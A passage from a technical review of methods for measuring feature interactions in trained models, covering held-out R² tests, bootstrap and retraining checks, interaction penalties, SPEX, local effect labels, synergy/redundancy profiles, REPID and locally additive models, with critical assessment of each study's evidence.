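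1. Record the network's output for a set of random masks, and set aside about a third of them.
2. Fit two models to the rest, one with main effects only and one that also has interactions.
3. Predict the outputs for the masks set aside, and compute R² for both models.
4. Divide the increase in R² by the share of variance that main effects left unexplained. If R² rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the interactions explain 0.15 of the remaining 0.20, or 75%.

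The main-effects model needs to be fitted separately. Deleting the interaction terms from the larger model makes the comparison unfair, because its main effects were fitted jointly with those terms. In the three-feature AND game, Faith-Shap at order two gives each feature −1/6 and each pair 1/2. Without the pairs, the model would predict −1/2 instead of 1 when all three features are present. The best main-effects model under the same rules gives each feature 1/3 and correctly predicts 1.

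| Result on the masks set aside | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions clearly raise R² | The interactions help predict the network's output | Check whether the gain is similar on lightly masked inputs |
| R² is about equal | The network is nearly additive here, or its interactions have a higher order | Add higher-order terms if R² is low |
| Interactions lower R² | The model has too many coefficients for the number of masks | Use more masks or coarser features |

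A three-way XOR shows why the second result is ambiguous. Its main effects and pairwise interactions both have an R² of 0, while a single term for all three features has an R² of 1.

The test also requires scores that combine into a prediction, such as Faith-Shap or the faithful Banzhaf index. KernelSHAP-IQ provides a prediction formula for the Shapley interaction index. If the analyst uses the held-out masks to choose the number of terms or other settings, the final R² must be computed on a third set of masks.

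Passing this test shows that the interactions describe the network, but they may not exist in the data. The false pairs in the Friedman networks are part of those networks' functions, so including them could improve predictions for masked inputs.

### New reference inputs

Any score that averages over reference inputs depends on which ones the analyst draws. In the earlier example of x₁x₂, half of the references give an interaction of 1 and half give 0, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. A 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.7 with 25 references and from about 0.4 to 0.6 with 100.

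For more complicated scores, the analyst can use the bootstrap, which means drawing rows from the sample with replacement, recomputing the whole score and repeating this many times. The analyst should redraw whole rows because the 250,000 predictions behind a partial dependence function come from only 500 independent rows. Treating every prediction as independent would make the interval far too narrow.

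Rare, extreme rows can make even a correct bootstrap misleading. Suppose one pair of rows in a thousand contributes half of the average quadrilateral score. A sample of 100 pairs has about a 90% chance of containing no such pair, and every bootstrap resample will then lack one too. Drawing a completely new sample is safer, and so is checking how much of the score comes from its few largest values.

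An interaction measurement that fails usually has overlapping intervals or a ranking that changes from one sample to the next. In Li and colleagues' networks for predicting concrete strength, the ten highest-scoring pairs had almost equal scores, and the top-ten lists from two samples shared only about seven or eight pairs, out of 28 possible. On California house prices, where the scores were less equal, the two lists shared about nine. When the leading scores are this close, it is better to report a group of pairs than a ranking.

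### Retraining on separate data

An interaction's strength can differ greatly between training runs even when the interval around it is narrow. Gao and Sun trained two models on separate parts of a French motor insurance dataset. In the first, the strongest interaction was between vehicle age and brand, with a strength of 0.151 on the logarithmic scale of claim rates. The second model reproduced 0.118 of this, or 78%, with a standard error of only 0.0002. The interaction between vehicle age and region ranked fifth in the first model, but the second reproduced just 3% of it.

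Their method, LENS, turns this comparison into a test. For each pair, it computes a table of joint partial dependence in each model, removes the main effects, and measures how much of the first table's pattern appears in the second. A pair passes if the reproduced pattern is at least a quarter as strong as the original and exceeds a minimum strength, normally 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions.

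The minimum strength matters because two networks can learn the same false pattern. On simulated data with no interactions and 50 features, a version of LENS without this minimum kept an average of 403 of the 1,225 pairs. The false patterns were typically less than 0.2% of the standard deviation of the predictions. With the minimum, LENS kept no pairs when the features were independent. On the ten benchmark functions, it found every true pair above the 2% level in neural networks and no false ones. An analyst who cares about weaker interactions would have to lower the minimum and accept more false positives.

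Retraining doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. When Gao and Sun added noisy copies of two interacting features, boosted trees learned weaker interactions involving the copies in both training runs, so LENS reported two false pairs in 19 of 20 cases. With neural networks, LENS reported only the true pair in 56 of 60 cases.

### Which interactions a penalised network retains

Di Cecco studied a different kind of change in training. Each network trained for 15 rounds without restrictions, and then Di Cecco gradually added a penalty on the quadrilateral statistic to the training objective. This statistic is the average squared mixed difference from swapping one feature between two rows. Di Cecco calls the plots of each feature's score over time "surrender curves". The table shows five of the eight features from one run on California house prices.

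| Feature | Score before the penalty | Score at the end | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 0.899 | 0.0007 | 1,342-fold |
| Longitude | 0.870 | 0.0006 | 1,518-fold |
| Average rooms | 0.592 | 0.0009 | 667-fold |
| Median income | 0.090 | 0.0008 | 113-fold |
| Average occupancy | 0.011 | 0.0019 | 6-fold |

Average occupancy had the lowest score of all eight features before the penalty and the highest at the end. Di Cecco had expected latitude and longitude to keep their interaction longest under the penalty, but the network apparently learned a nearly additive substitute for much of it.

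Di Cecco repeated the experiment with five random seeds on each of four datasets (California house prices, wine, abalone and Boston house prices). The rank correlation between the features' scores before the penalty and their scores at the end averaged 0.25 across the 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.29 and a range of −0.26 to 0.81. The first seed had given correlations close to zero on all four datasets, which suggested no relationship, but the other seeds showed a weak positive one.

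Interaction scores may be a poor guide to which pair terms to keep when replacing a network with an additive model plus a few pair terms. Main effects may be able to largely replace an interaction with a high score, so leaving it out could harm the simpler model less than leaving out one with a lower score.

The evidence for this is limited. The experiment used small networks on tabular data and scored features rather than pairs. It also compared two stages of the same training run, rather than a finished network and an additive model fitted afterwards. The final scores were so small that noise may have scrambled their order, which would lower the correlation. Other results are more favourable to choosing pairs by score. On California house prices, Tsang, Cheng and Liu's additive model nearly matched the full network with only a few top-ranked pairs. On the French insurance data, the roughly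 12 pairs that LENS selected gave an additive model 90% of the improvement it gained from adding every pair.

A sensible compromise is to use scores to propose pairs, then refit the simpler model with and without each pair and compare the errors on new data. A lower error shows that the pair's term is useful, but it doesn't prove that the features interact. In Gao and Sun's simulation with three true interactions, a method that chose the number of pairs by validation error always kept 20, the maximum allowed. Many of the false pairs included a feature with a curved main effect, and the extra term helped the model fit that curve.

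## What interaction measures add to an explanation

Interaction scores make an explanation longer, so they need to give the reader something that single-feature scores don't. They might identify the important features more accurately, show when a simple plot is reliable, or lead to a simpler model. There is reasonable evidence for all three benefits, but much less evidence that interaction scores help people understand a model.

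### Finding the features that matter

Single-feature scores can point to the wrong features when some are redundant. Suppose a model's output is 10 if at least one of sentences A and B is present, plus 6 if sentence C is present. Removing C always lowers the output by 6. Removing either A or B lowers it by only 5 on average over random combinations of the sentences, because each matters only when the other is missing. Someone who wants to remove the two most influential sentences would therefore choose C and either A or B, and the output would fall from 16 to 10. Removing both A and B would lower it to 6, but a reader can see this only from their interaction of −10.

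Butler and colleagues tested whether ProxySPEX, which finds interactions by fitting boosted trees to masked outputs, has this advantage on real inputs. They used film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images:

1. Fit ProxySPEX and LASSO, a linear regression without interactions, using 8n log₂ n masks for n features.
2. With each fitted model, find the set of r features whose removal should change the output most.
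3. Remove those features and record the actual change as a fraction of the original output.

The features chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than those chosen with LASSO. SPEX needs more masks than this test used, so it did better than LASSO only on film reviews. In an earlier, similar test, Kang and colleagues gave SPEX more masks, and it did better than single-feature methods on long inputs.

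A few inputs can dominate the average behind the 20% figure because the calculation divides by the model's output. For question answering, that output was the log-perplexity of the model's original answer, which is close to zero when the model is confident.

In one case, finding an interaction also led to a fix. Butler and colleagues describe a version of the trolley problem with the moral ambiguity removed, so that "True" was the right answer. GPT-4o mini gave that answer only 8% of the time. Shapley values for single words pointed to "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found a strong synergy between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four words with synonyms, the failure rate dropped to almost zero. This is only one prompt, and the successful replacement changed more words than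 the unsuccessful one. A fairer test would compare it with replacing the four words that have the highest Shapley values.

### Attention heads and training images

Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to decide which attention heads to remove from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32) with 96 heads each. For each group, they switched off 5,000 random sets of heads, measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions on US history, and fitted ProxySPEX and LASSO to the results. They then used each fitted model to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned networks on the remaining 111 questions.

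ProxySPEX's choices gave higher accuracy than LASSO's, and higher than the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. Some pruned networks were more accurate than the full one. As with steering features, interactions are useful here because the task is to choose a good combination. However, with 111 test questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. All the comparisons also use the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

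In the fitted models, the heads' effects were mostly additive in the early layers. Interactions were stronger in the later layers, mainly between heads in the same layer. The procedure may have created some of these interactions. After switching off heads, the researchers scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads in that layer to compensate, so removing one head changed the contributions of the others in its layer. But they did this at every depth, so the scaling alone doesn't explain why interactions were stronger in the later layers.

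In another case study, the features were the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled photographs. Each coalition is a set of training images, and finding its value means training a network on them. Butler and colleagues used 300,000 networks that other researchers had already trained on random halves of the data. For 60 test images, they measured how far the correct class's logit exceeded the highest incorrect one. Redundant groups tended to contain similar images, such as dogs with similar silhouettes that affected the prediction for a horse. Synergistic groups often mixed classes. The group for one test image of a car consisted of a sports car, a yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle.

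These examples are plausible, but they don't test the method. Butler and colleagues suggest removing redundant images from training sets and keeping synergistic ones, but they didn't retrain a network to test this. They also acknowledge that their rule for finding synergy is rough, since one "synergistic" group contained redundant images of birds. The rule ranks groups by their Möbius coefficients. For a pair, this coefficient describes what happens when a network trains on only those two images, but every network in the study trained on about 25,000.

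### When a one-feature curve is reliable

Analysts often plot a model's output against one feature while holding the others at their averages. In the house-price example, a large size adds more to the price in a good location than in a bad one, so the shape of the size curve depends on the location chosen. In an additive model, changing the other features only moves the curve up or down. One curve is therefore enough for a feature with no interactions, and nearly enough if its interactions are small.

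Bordt and von Luxburg prove a related result for Shapley values. With marginal replacement, the value function of an additive model is

v(S) = c + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

where the first sum covers the features in S and the second covers the rest. Adding feature i always changes v by fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)], whichever features are already present, so this difference is its Shapley value. If we plot a feature's Shapley values against the feature itself, the points trace the model's own curve, up to a constant. This is true even when the features are strongly correlated. With conditional replacement, the proof requires independent features.

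Bordt and von Luxburg checked this on an additive model trained on US travel data, using a standard program that estimates Shapley values. For the feature they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the model's curve. In a model with interactions, two people of the same age can have different Shapley values for age, so the points spread out vertically. They saw this spread in a nearest-neighbour model that predicts income, and it shrank as they scored higher-order interactions separately. If the Shapley estimates are accurate, vertical spread in such a plot makes interactions easy to notice.

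Di Cecco plotted one-feature curves for networks trained to predict California house prices with different penalties on interaction. The curves for median income and house age were nearly the same at every penalty, including none. Those for latitude and longitude changed shape and settled only under a strong penalty. But each penalty produces a different network, so the settled curves don't describe the original one. To check a single trained network, Di Cecco suggests drawing the same curve several times with the other features held at different values. If the curves are parallel, any one of them is enough.

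### What it costs to remove interactions

If the curves aren't parallel, one option is to retrain the network with Di Cecco's penalty on the average squared mixed difference. The table gives results for California house prices at several penalty strengths, averaged over three runs of a network with one hidden layer.

| Penalty strength λ | Average squared mixed difference | Test error (mean squared) |
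|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.370 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.399 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.423 |

The mild penalty described in the first section (λ = 0.1) removed 91% of the measured interaction while increasing error by 2%. Di Cecco concludes that most of the interactions were redundant, because a nearly additive function could replace them. However, the 91% refers to a squared quantity. The typical mixed difference fell by 71%, from about $92,000 to $27,000, so a single curve per feature could still be quite misleading for this network.

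The penalty also increases error more for a more accurate network. With two hidden layers, the error was 0.282 without a penalty and 0.328 with λ = 1, an increase of 16%. Exactly additive networks had errors of 0.376 to 0.388. An additive model made of one-split decision trees had an error of 0.338, so the additive networks' higher errors came partly from how they fit the curves, not just from additivity.

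On small datasets, the penalty can improve accuracy. For 1,599 red wines, λ = 3 lowered the error in predicting quality from 0.480 to 0.454, and penalties between 0.3 and 3 helped in all ten runs. On two medical datasets, λ = 1 lowered the cross-entropy, a measure of error for predicted probabilities, from 0.565 to 0.482 for 768 patients and from 0.642 to 0.354 for 303 patients. A network with little data can easily learn interactions that are only noise, which would explain these gains. For the strength of concrete, however, only the weakest penalty tested helped, in eight of ten runs, and Di Cecco attributes a larger gain in an earlier three-run test partly to luck.

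Dropout, a common training method that sets random inputs or hidden units to zero, may have a similar effect. If it drops each input with probability p, all k features in an interaction are kept with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.5, that is 25% for a pair and about 6% for four features. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021) show in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* that dropout therefore suppresses high-order interactions most. On bicycle-rental data with real interactions, the best dropout rate was zero. Di Cecco didn't compare the penalty with dropout, which might have given some of the same gains on the small datasets with less computation.

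Another objection is that forcing a model to be exactly additive can make its curves too jagged to read. If the data contain real interactions, the best additive approximation may need sharp jumps to make up for the missing terms. Di Cecco notes that the designers of neural additive models introduced special units to fit such jumps. An extreme case is Kolmogorov's theorem of 1957, which builds any continuous function of several variables from functions of one variable. Those functions can't in general be smooth. (The theorem also applies functions to sums, so its formula isn't an additive model.)

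Di Cecco therefore argues that a network with smooth curves and a small, measured amount of interaction can be easier to interpret than an exactly additive one. This seems reasonable, but the paper doesn't measure how jagged the curves are. In its plots, the latitude and longitude curves were most irregular without a penalty.

### Additive models with a few pairs

An analyst can build an additive model that keeps a few pairwise interactions, so that a reader can see the whole model as one curve per feature and one heatmap per pair. With eight features, including every pair would mean 28 heatmaps, so the analyst uses interaction scores to choose among them. As with Neural Interaction Detection, the analyst adds the highest-scoring pairs one at a time and refits the model, but stops when the error on validation data no longer falls noticeably. Rankings can change from one training run to the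 next, so some lower-scoring pairs are worth trying too. Finally, the analyst purifies the pair terms, so that each heatmap shows only what the curves can't, and measures the final model's error on data not used for any of these choices.

Strong interactions don't necessarily make a model more accurate. Bordt and von Luxburg compared several types of model on four tabular datasets by the average order of their terms, weighted by size. Additive models without pairwise terms did fairly well, although a model with interactions was usually slightly better on the more complex datasets. The nearest-neighbour models had especially high-order interactions but tended to be less accurate than the additive ones.

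### Do interactions help people understand a model?

Few researchers have tested what interaction measures add to an explanation. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, explain a prediction with a tree of phrases. For "not very good", the tree first joins "very" and "good" into a positive phrase, then adds "not" to form a negative one. They showed eleven graduate students explanations of two networks and asked which network was more accurate. The less accurate one was a copy of the other with some weights randomised, which lowered accuracy on film reviews from 85.8% to 79.8%.

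The students could identify the better network from the trees, and they ranked the trees as more trustworthy than other explanations. According to *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021), the trees were the only explanations that let people do better than chance on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. However, each phrase's score includes the main effects of its words, so the experiment supports showing groups of features but provides little evidence about interaction scores themselves. Random damage to a network may also be easier to notice than a flaw it learned from data.

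Separating interactions from main effects seems to be difficult even for experts. Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025), in *FINCH*, tested a tool that adds one feature to a plot at a time. For bicycle rentals, it might show the average number by hour for all days, then for weekends, then for winter weekends. Five machine-learning experts gave the tool a usability score of 82 out of 100, but all five struggled with the view that separates main effects from interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it. The tool averages predictions over similar real examples, so correlated features can make its curves differ even when the model is additive.

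*EUCA* (2021) interviewed 32 adults without technical knowledge of AI about several kinds of explanation. Only a few could correctly read a heatmap of two interacting features, which is also the usual way to show a pair in an additive model. Participants wanted the system to suggest which pairs to look at and to put the most important ones first.

These three studies involved only 48 people. None tested whether people predict a model's behaviour better with interaction scores than with single-feature scores, which would be the most direct evidence. Some papers instead compare explanations with human labels. Kang and colleagues, for example, report that SPEX's interactions matched the sentences people had marked as necessary for answering a question. If SPEX is right, this shows that the model used sensible evidence, but not that a reader would find the explanation useful. In their survey,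 Tsang and colleagues called for better user studies and new ways to display interactions among several features.

### The cost of long lists

ProxySPEX needs about 200 coefficients to describe one prediction well, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single-feature scores. Individual coefficients are also hard to interpret, because the sign of a five-word Fourier term depends on whether an odd or even number of those words remain. Möbius coefficients are easier to interpret, but each five-word Fourier coefficient contributes to the Möbius coefficients of 31 groups of words.

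An analyst can shorten the list to the ten largest terms, but the full list's R² does not apply to the shorter list. It is better to refit those ten terms and compare their R² on held-out masks with that of the ten best single-feature terms. If the two R² values are similar, the single-feature list is the better explanation because it is easier to read.

For an important pair of features, the four outputs used to compute the mixed difference may be clearer than any score, because a reader can compare them without knowing what an interaction index is.

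## What an average hides about individual predictions

Four outputs are enough to show how two features interact at one input. A dataset-level score averages many such comparisons, so two models with the same score can have quite different interactions at individual inputs. The average may hide an interaction's sign, how the features affect each other, which other features the interaction depends on, and where in the data it occurs.

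### Opposite signs

Like the pairwise H-statistic, an average of local scores misses the interaction between x₁ and x₂ in f = x₁x₂x₃. If each input is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the mixed difference for changing x₁ and x₂ from −1 to 1 is 4 when x₃ is 1 and −4 when x₃ is −1, so the average is zero.

How much an average hides depends on whether we average the signed scores, their absolute values or their squares. The table compares three sets of ten predictions.

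| Local scores | Signed average | Average absolute value | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for all ten | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 for five, −2 for five | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 for one, 0 for nine | 2 | 2 | 6.3 |

All three averages are worth reporting, since they need no extra model calls. A signed average much closer to zero than the absolute average means opposite signs have cancelled. A root mean square well above the absolute average means a few predictions account for most of the interaction. We have to look at the local scores to find out which predictions those are.

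With marginal replacement, the signed average of the local scores can be zero whether or not the model's features interact. This happens for any model when the features are independent and the reference inputs come from the same population as the predictions, because all four outputs in the mixed difference then have the same average. In the price example, if the four kinds of house are equally common, the local score is 25 for two of them and −25 for the other two, which averages to zero.

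*REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) adds up the absolute values of a pair's Shapley interaction scores across predictions, so positive and negative scores don't cancel. It then divides this sum by the total for all pairs that include the pair's first feature, which gives the pair's share of that feature's pairwise interactions. Main effects don't change the resulting ranking, but a correlation between the two features can.

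The sign of a local score is also easy to misread, because it describes one input relative to the reference data and not the pair of features in general. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) points out that a term c·x₁x₂ produces an average local interaction of c(x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the features' averages. Even if c is negative, the score is positive for an input with one feature above its average and the other below.

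### One score for two kinds of behaviour

Two predictions can have the same interaction score, including its sign, for opposite reasons. Oh's example uses two on/off features and reference inputs where all four combinations are equally common. In the first prediction, the model computes OR and both features are on, while in the second, the model computes AND and only the first feature is on.

| Model and input | Neither known | First known | Second known | Both known | Interaction |
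|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR at (1, 1) | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| AND at (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The usual reading of a negative interaction as redundancy is right for the OR model, where either feature can substitute for the other. It is wrong for the AND model, where the first feature has no effect because the second is off.

Oh's method distinguishes the two cases by running the model on four inputs for each feature and each background row:

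1. the input to be explained,
2. that input with the feature's value taken from the background row,
3. the background row with the feature's value taken from the input,
4. the background row.

Di Cecco's quadrilateral statistic uses the same four points but combines them into one number. Oh averages three differences over 100 or 200 background rows:

- A, the feature's effect alone, is the output for the background row with the feature's value from the input, minus the output for the background row.
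- B, its effect in context, is the output for the input, minus the output for the input with the feature's value from the background row.
- C, the effect of the other features, is the output for the input with the feature's value from the background row, minus the output for the background row.

The interaction is B − A. Each feature then gets the first label in this table whose rule it meets:

| Label | Rule |
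|---|---|
| Inactive | A and B are both negligible |
| Standalone | A and B are about equal |
| Reversed | A and B have opposite signs |
| Amplified | B is larger in size than A |
| Redundant | B is smaller than A, and the other features make up at least half of the lost effect |
| Gated | B is smaller than A, and the other features don't make up for it |

By default, an effect is negligible if it is below a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's outputs. In both the OR and the AND example, the first feature has A = 0.25 and B = 0. But C is 0.25 for OR, which makes the feature redundant, and −0.25 for AND, which makes it gated.

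Oh also explained a random forest's predictions of medical charges. Smoking alone adds about $18,800 to a smoker's prediction. Its interaction with other features added another $7,198 on average for seven smokers with a body-mass index of at least 30, but subtracted $8,804 for smokers with a lower index. The total effect of smoking is therefore about $26,000 in the first group and $10,000 in the second, and a signed average over all smokers would hide much of this difference.

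As a check, Oh shows that smoking's effect in context correlates at 0.96 with the change in the prediction from flipping the person's smoking status. This is weak evidence because a high correlation is expected. Replacing a yes/no feature with background values either flips it or leaves it unchanged, so the effect in context is the effect of a flip multiplied by the share of background rows with the other smoking status.

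Single-feature scores conceal these differences too. Oh compared features across predictions from random forests on four datasets, keeping only features with a confident label other than "inactive". When two of these features had nearly equal SHAP values (Shapley values computed with a popular software package), their labels differed in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset. In two wines, for instance, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but its effect was standalone in one and amplified in the other. A classifier given only the SHAP value predicted the label with 37% accuracy, below the 47% from always choosing the most common label.

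To test the labels, Oh trained random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on functions with known rules. The labels were correct in 86% to 88% of cases overall, but in only 76% of gated cases and 74% of redundant ones. Labels based only on a feature's own n-Shapley score and its pair score never got a redundant or gated case right. But applying Oh's rules to n-Shapley scores, with the other features' scores in place of C, was about as accurate as Oh's own method. Ordinary interaction methods therefore provide the information needed for these labels, if one doesn't reduce it to a single pair score.

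The method is slightly worse than dedicated methods at finding which features interact. In trained models, 86% to 91% of its top-ranked pairs were true interactions, compared with 91% to 95% for the dedicated methods. The labels also depend on the threshold below which an effect counts as negligible. When Oh made the threshold ten times smaller, the labels' agreement with the true function fell from 95% to between 60% and 70%. Oh didn't test whether the labels help people understand a prediction.

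### Three-way interactions in pair scores

Pair scores can also hide the number of features that an interaction needs. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, study a three-way XOR, whose output is 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are on. If each reference value is on or off with equal probability, knowing one or two inputs reveals nothing. The value function stays at 1/2 until all three are known and then becomes 0 or 1. Apart from the constant 1/2, this is the three-feature AND game multiplied by 1/2 or −1/2, so we can reuse the scores from that game:

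| Method | Each pair | All three features |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | ±1/4 | ±1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor, maximum order two | ±1/6 | No score |
| Faith-Shap, maximum order two | ±1/4 | No score |
| Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap, maximum order three | 0 | ±1/2 |

Aghilar and colleagues prove that pair scores for the three-way XOR are either zero, which hides the interaction, or ±1/4, which makes it look like three separate pairwise interactions. They present the result as exact for this function, not as a proof that interaction scores fail in general. They expect the same problem whenever a function has only interactions of order three or higher.

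The zeros in the theorem occur only when the maximum order is three, and at that order the same methods correctly give the group of three a score of ±1/2. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against reporting only pairs than against interaction scores in general.

### Uniqueness, redundancy and synergy

Aghilar and colleagues propose replacing the single score with three numbers for each feature. Their method, Stochastic Hi-Fi, measures how much adding the feature to a coalition reduces the model's error, and repeats this for many coalitions of the other features:

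- Uniqueness is the smallest reduction in any coalition.
- Redundancy is the reduction when no other feature is present, minus uniqueness.
- Synergy is the largest reduction in any coalition, minus the reduction when no other feature is present.

In the three-way XOR, the expected squared error stays at 1/2 until all three features are known, then drops to 0. Each feature therefore has a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1/2.

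The three numbers also distinguish the OR and AND examples. For OR at (1, 1), the first feature has a redundancy of 0.25, and its uniqueness and synergy are zero. For AND at (1, 0), it has a uniqueness of −0.25 and a synergy of 0.25. Adding it before the second feature raises the error, because it makes an output of 1 look more likely when the true output is 0. Adding it after the second feature does not raise the error. "Synergy" here means only that this increase in error disappears, so the names can mislead.

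The profile depends on the most extreme coalitions, so one unusual combination of features can determine it. When there are many features, an analyst can test only some coalitions and may miss the one with the smallest reduction, which would make uniqueness look too high.

Aghilar and colleagues report that on networks trained to compute XOR, their method recovered up to 411 times as much interaction as pair scores did. This doesn't fit their own theorem, because a pair synergy of 1/2 is only twice as large as a Shapley interaction index of ±1/4. One possible explanation is that scores of opposite sign cancelled when they were averaged over inputs.

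Their test on a language model is more informative. They studied ten attention heads that help GPT-2 predict the correct name in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to", where the answer is "Mary". They switched the heads off in all 1,024 combinations, replacing the output of each switched-off head with its average, and measured how strongly the model's output favored the correct name. They defined the synergy of a pair of heads as the largest positive mixed difference across all combinations of the other eight heads, and its redundancy as the largest negative one.

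| Heads | Average synergy | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction with S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token with induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Name-mover heads with each other | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| S-inhibition heads with each other | 0.200 | 0.039 |

Induction and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice, S-inhibition heads suppress the repeated name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining one. The induction and duplicate-token heads are redundant, which makes sense because both detect the repetition. The name-mover heads show both synergy and redundancy, depending on which other heads are active, so the two would partly cancel in a signed average.

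One name-mover head seemed slightly harmful when tested alone, with an effect of −0.24, but raised the preference for the correct name by 0.78 in its best combination. Testing heads one at a time would miss its contribution. These figures are averages over prompts, so they don't show whether the heads work together the same way in every sentence.

### Small, medium and large contexts

An interaction can also depend on how many other features are present. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* groups each feature pair's mixed differences by that number and averages them within each group. It then takes the absolute value of each average and averages the results over pairs and inputs.

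The results formed a U-shape, with strong interactions when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the features were present, and weak ones when about half were. This pattern appeared in networks for images, text, 3D shapes and tables, in some cases by the tenth round of training.

They explain it by the number of possible contexts. With 20 other features, there is one context in which none is present and one in which all are, but 184,756 in which exactly ten are. During training, each context pushes the network's weights in a somewhat different direction, and these pushes partly cancel. If n is the number of features and m is the number of others present, they prove that the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

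(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m)

where C(n − 2, m) is the number of contexts. The proof assumes that the pushes average to zero. The formula also matches the measurements only if one replaces n with a much smaller number, which the researchers justify by the redundancy of the features that networks learn.

Averaging may produce part of the U-shape. If a pair's mixed difference were 1 or −1 at random in each context, its average over 184,756 contexts would typically be about 0.002, even though the pair interacts in every one. A low score for medium-sized contexts could therefore mean that the interactions are weak or vary in sign. Averaging absolute values over contexts would help distinguish the two.

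The choice of index matters because the Banzhaf index puts more weight on medium-sized contexts than the Shapley interaction index does. The mixed difference with all other features at their actual values is also worth computing when the goal is to explain the prediction for a complete input.

### Individual curves

The simplest way to see where in the data an interaction occurs is to plot the curves from the PINT test, which show how each row's output changes as one feature varies. These individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves are parallel if the feature doesn't interact with any other, and their average is the partial dependence curve.

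In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, predicted rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days but rise to one broad peak around midday on days off. The average curve mixes the two patterns and describes neither kind of day well.

The average can even make a feature appear to have no effect. Herbinger and colleagues trained a small neural network on data in which the output rises by 3 for each unit of x₁ if x₃ is positive and falls by 3 if it isn't. The average curve for x₁ is nearly flat, while the individual curves slope steeply up or down.

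Individual curves show that a feature interacts with another, but not which one. The curves can be coloured by a second feature to look for an interaction, as with working days and days off, but this becomes impractical when there are many features to try or when several interact at once.

### Splitting the data where the curves differ

REPID automates the search. For one feature of interest, it looks for groups of rows whose curves have similar shapes:

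1. Subtract each curve's own average, so that only its shape matters.
2. At each point along the feature's range, add up the squared distances between the individual curves and the average curve. The total over all points measures the spread.
3. For every other feature and every possible threshold, split the rows in two and compute the spread within each part.
4. Keep the split that leaves the smallest total spread, and repeat within each part.

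Centring in step 1 removes the other features' main effects, so Herbinger and colleagues can prove that the spread comes only from interactions with the feature of interest. For f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂, with each feature averaging zero, a row's centred curve for x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂ and the average curve is x₁. The difference between them is the interaction term, x₁x₂.

In one simulation, the effect of x₂ had a slope of −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two other features. The average slope is 4, which is wrong for every row. REPID was applied to a random forest trained on these data. It first split on the feature that changes the slope most, which removed 83.5% of the spread in x₂'s effect. Splits on the second feature removed another 14%. These percentages also serve as interaction scores for the features used in the splits.

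GADGET, which Herbinger and colleagues introduced with the PINT test, extends this method to several features of interest by choosing one set of regions that reduces their combined spread. In the neural network example, it split the data at x₃ = −0.003, almost exactly where the slope changes sign, and the curves within each region were nearly parallel. It can also use other kinds of effect, such as Shapley values or the model's local slopes, which help with correlated features because they avoid moving a row far from its actual values.

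### Locally additive models

REPID and GADGET explain a finished model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) instead uses the regions to build a new one, called a conditionally additive local model (CALM). Each feature has several possible curves, and the values of the other features determine which one applies:

f(x) = c + Σ fᵢ,ᵣ(xᵢ)

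Here r is the region for feature i. To find the regions, the researchers train an accurate black-box model and apply REPID-style splits to it. They keep only the splits that clearly improve an additive approximation of that model, then fit the curves to the original data.

The plot for bicycle rentals shows the effect of the hour of the day with one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A reader can find both numbers in this plot without combining a curve with several heatmaps.

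The comparison of CALMs with other models covers 24 datasets and counts a difference only if it exceeds the variation between test folds. CALMs were more accurate than an additive model on 11 datasets and never less accurate. Against an additive model with pairwise heatmaps, they were more accurate on one dataset, tied on 12 and less accurate on 11. On average, CALMs added about eight curves to the additive model, while the pairwise model needed about 15 heatmaps.

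In a study, 25 people correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour when using the curves and 34% when using heatmaps. The researchers didn't balance the order of the two formats, so practice may explain some of the difference.

### What regional averages still conceal

A regional curve is still an average, and individual predictions can differ from it. REPID split Titanic passengers by sex, class, fare and port of embarkation to explain the effect of age on a random forest's survival predictions. This removed 64% of the spread between individual curves, leaving 36% within the regions.

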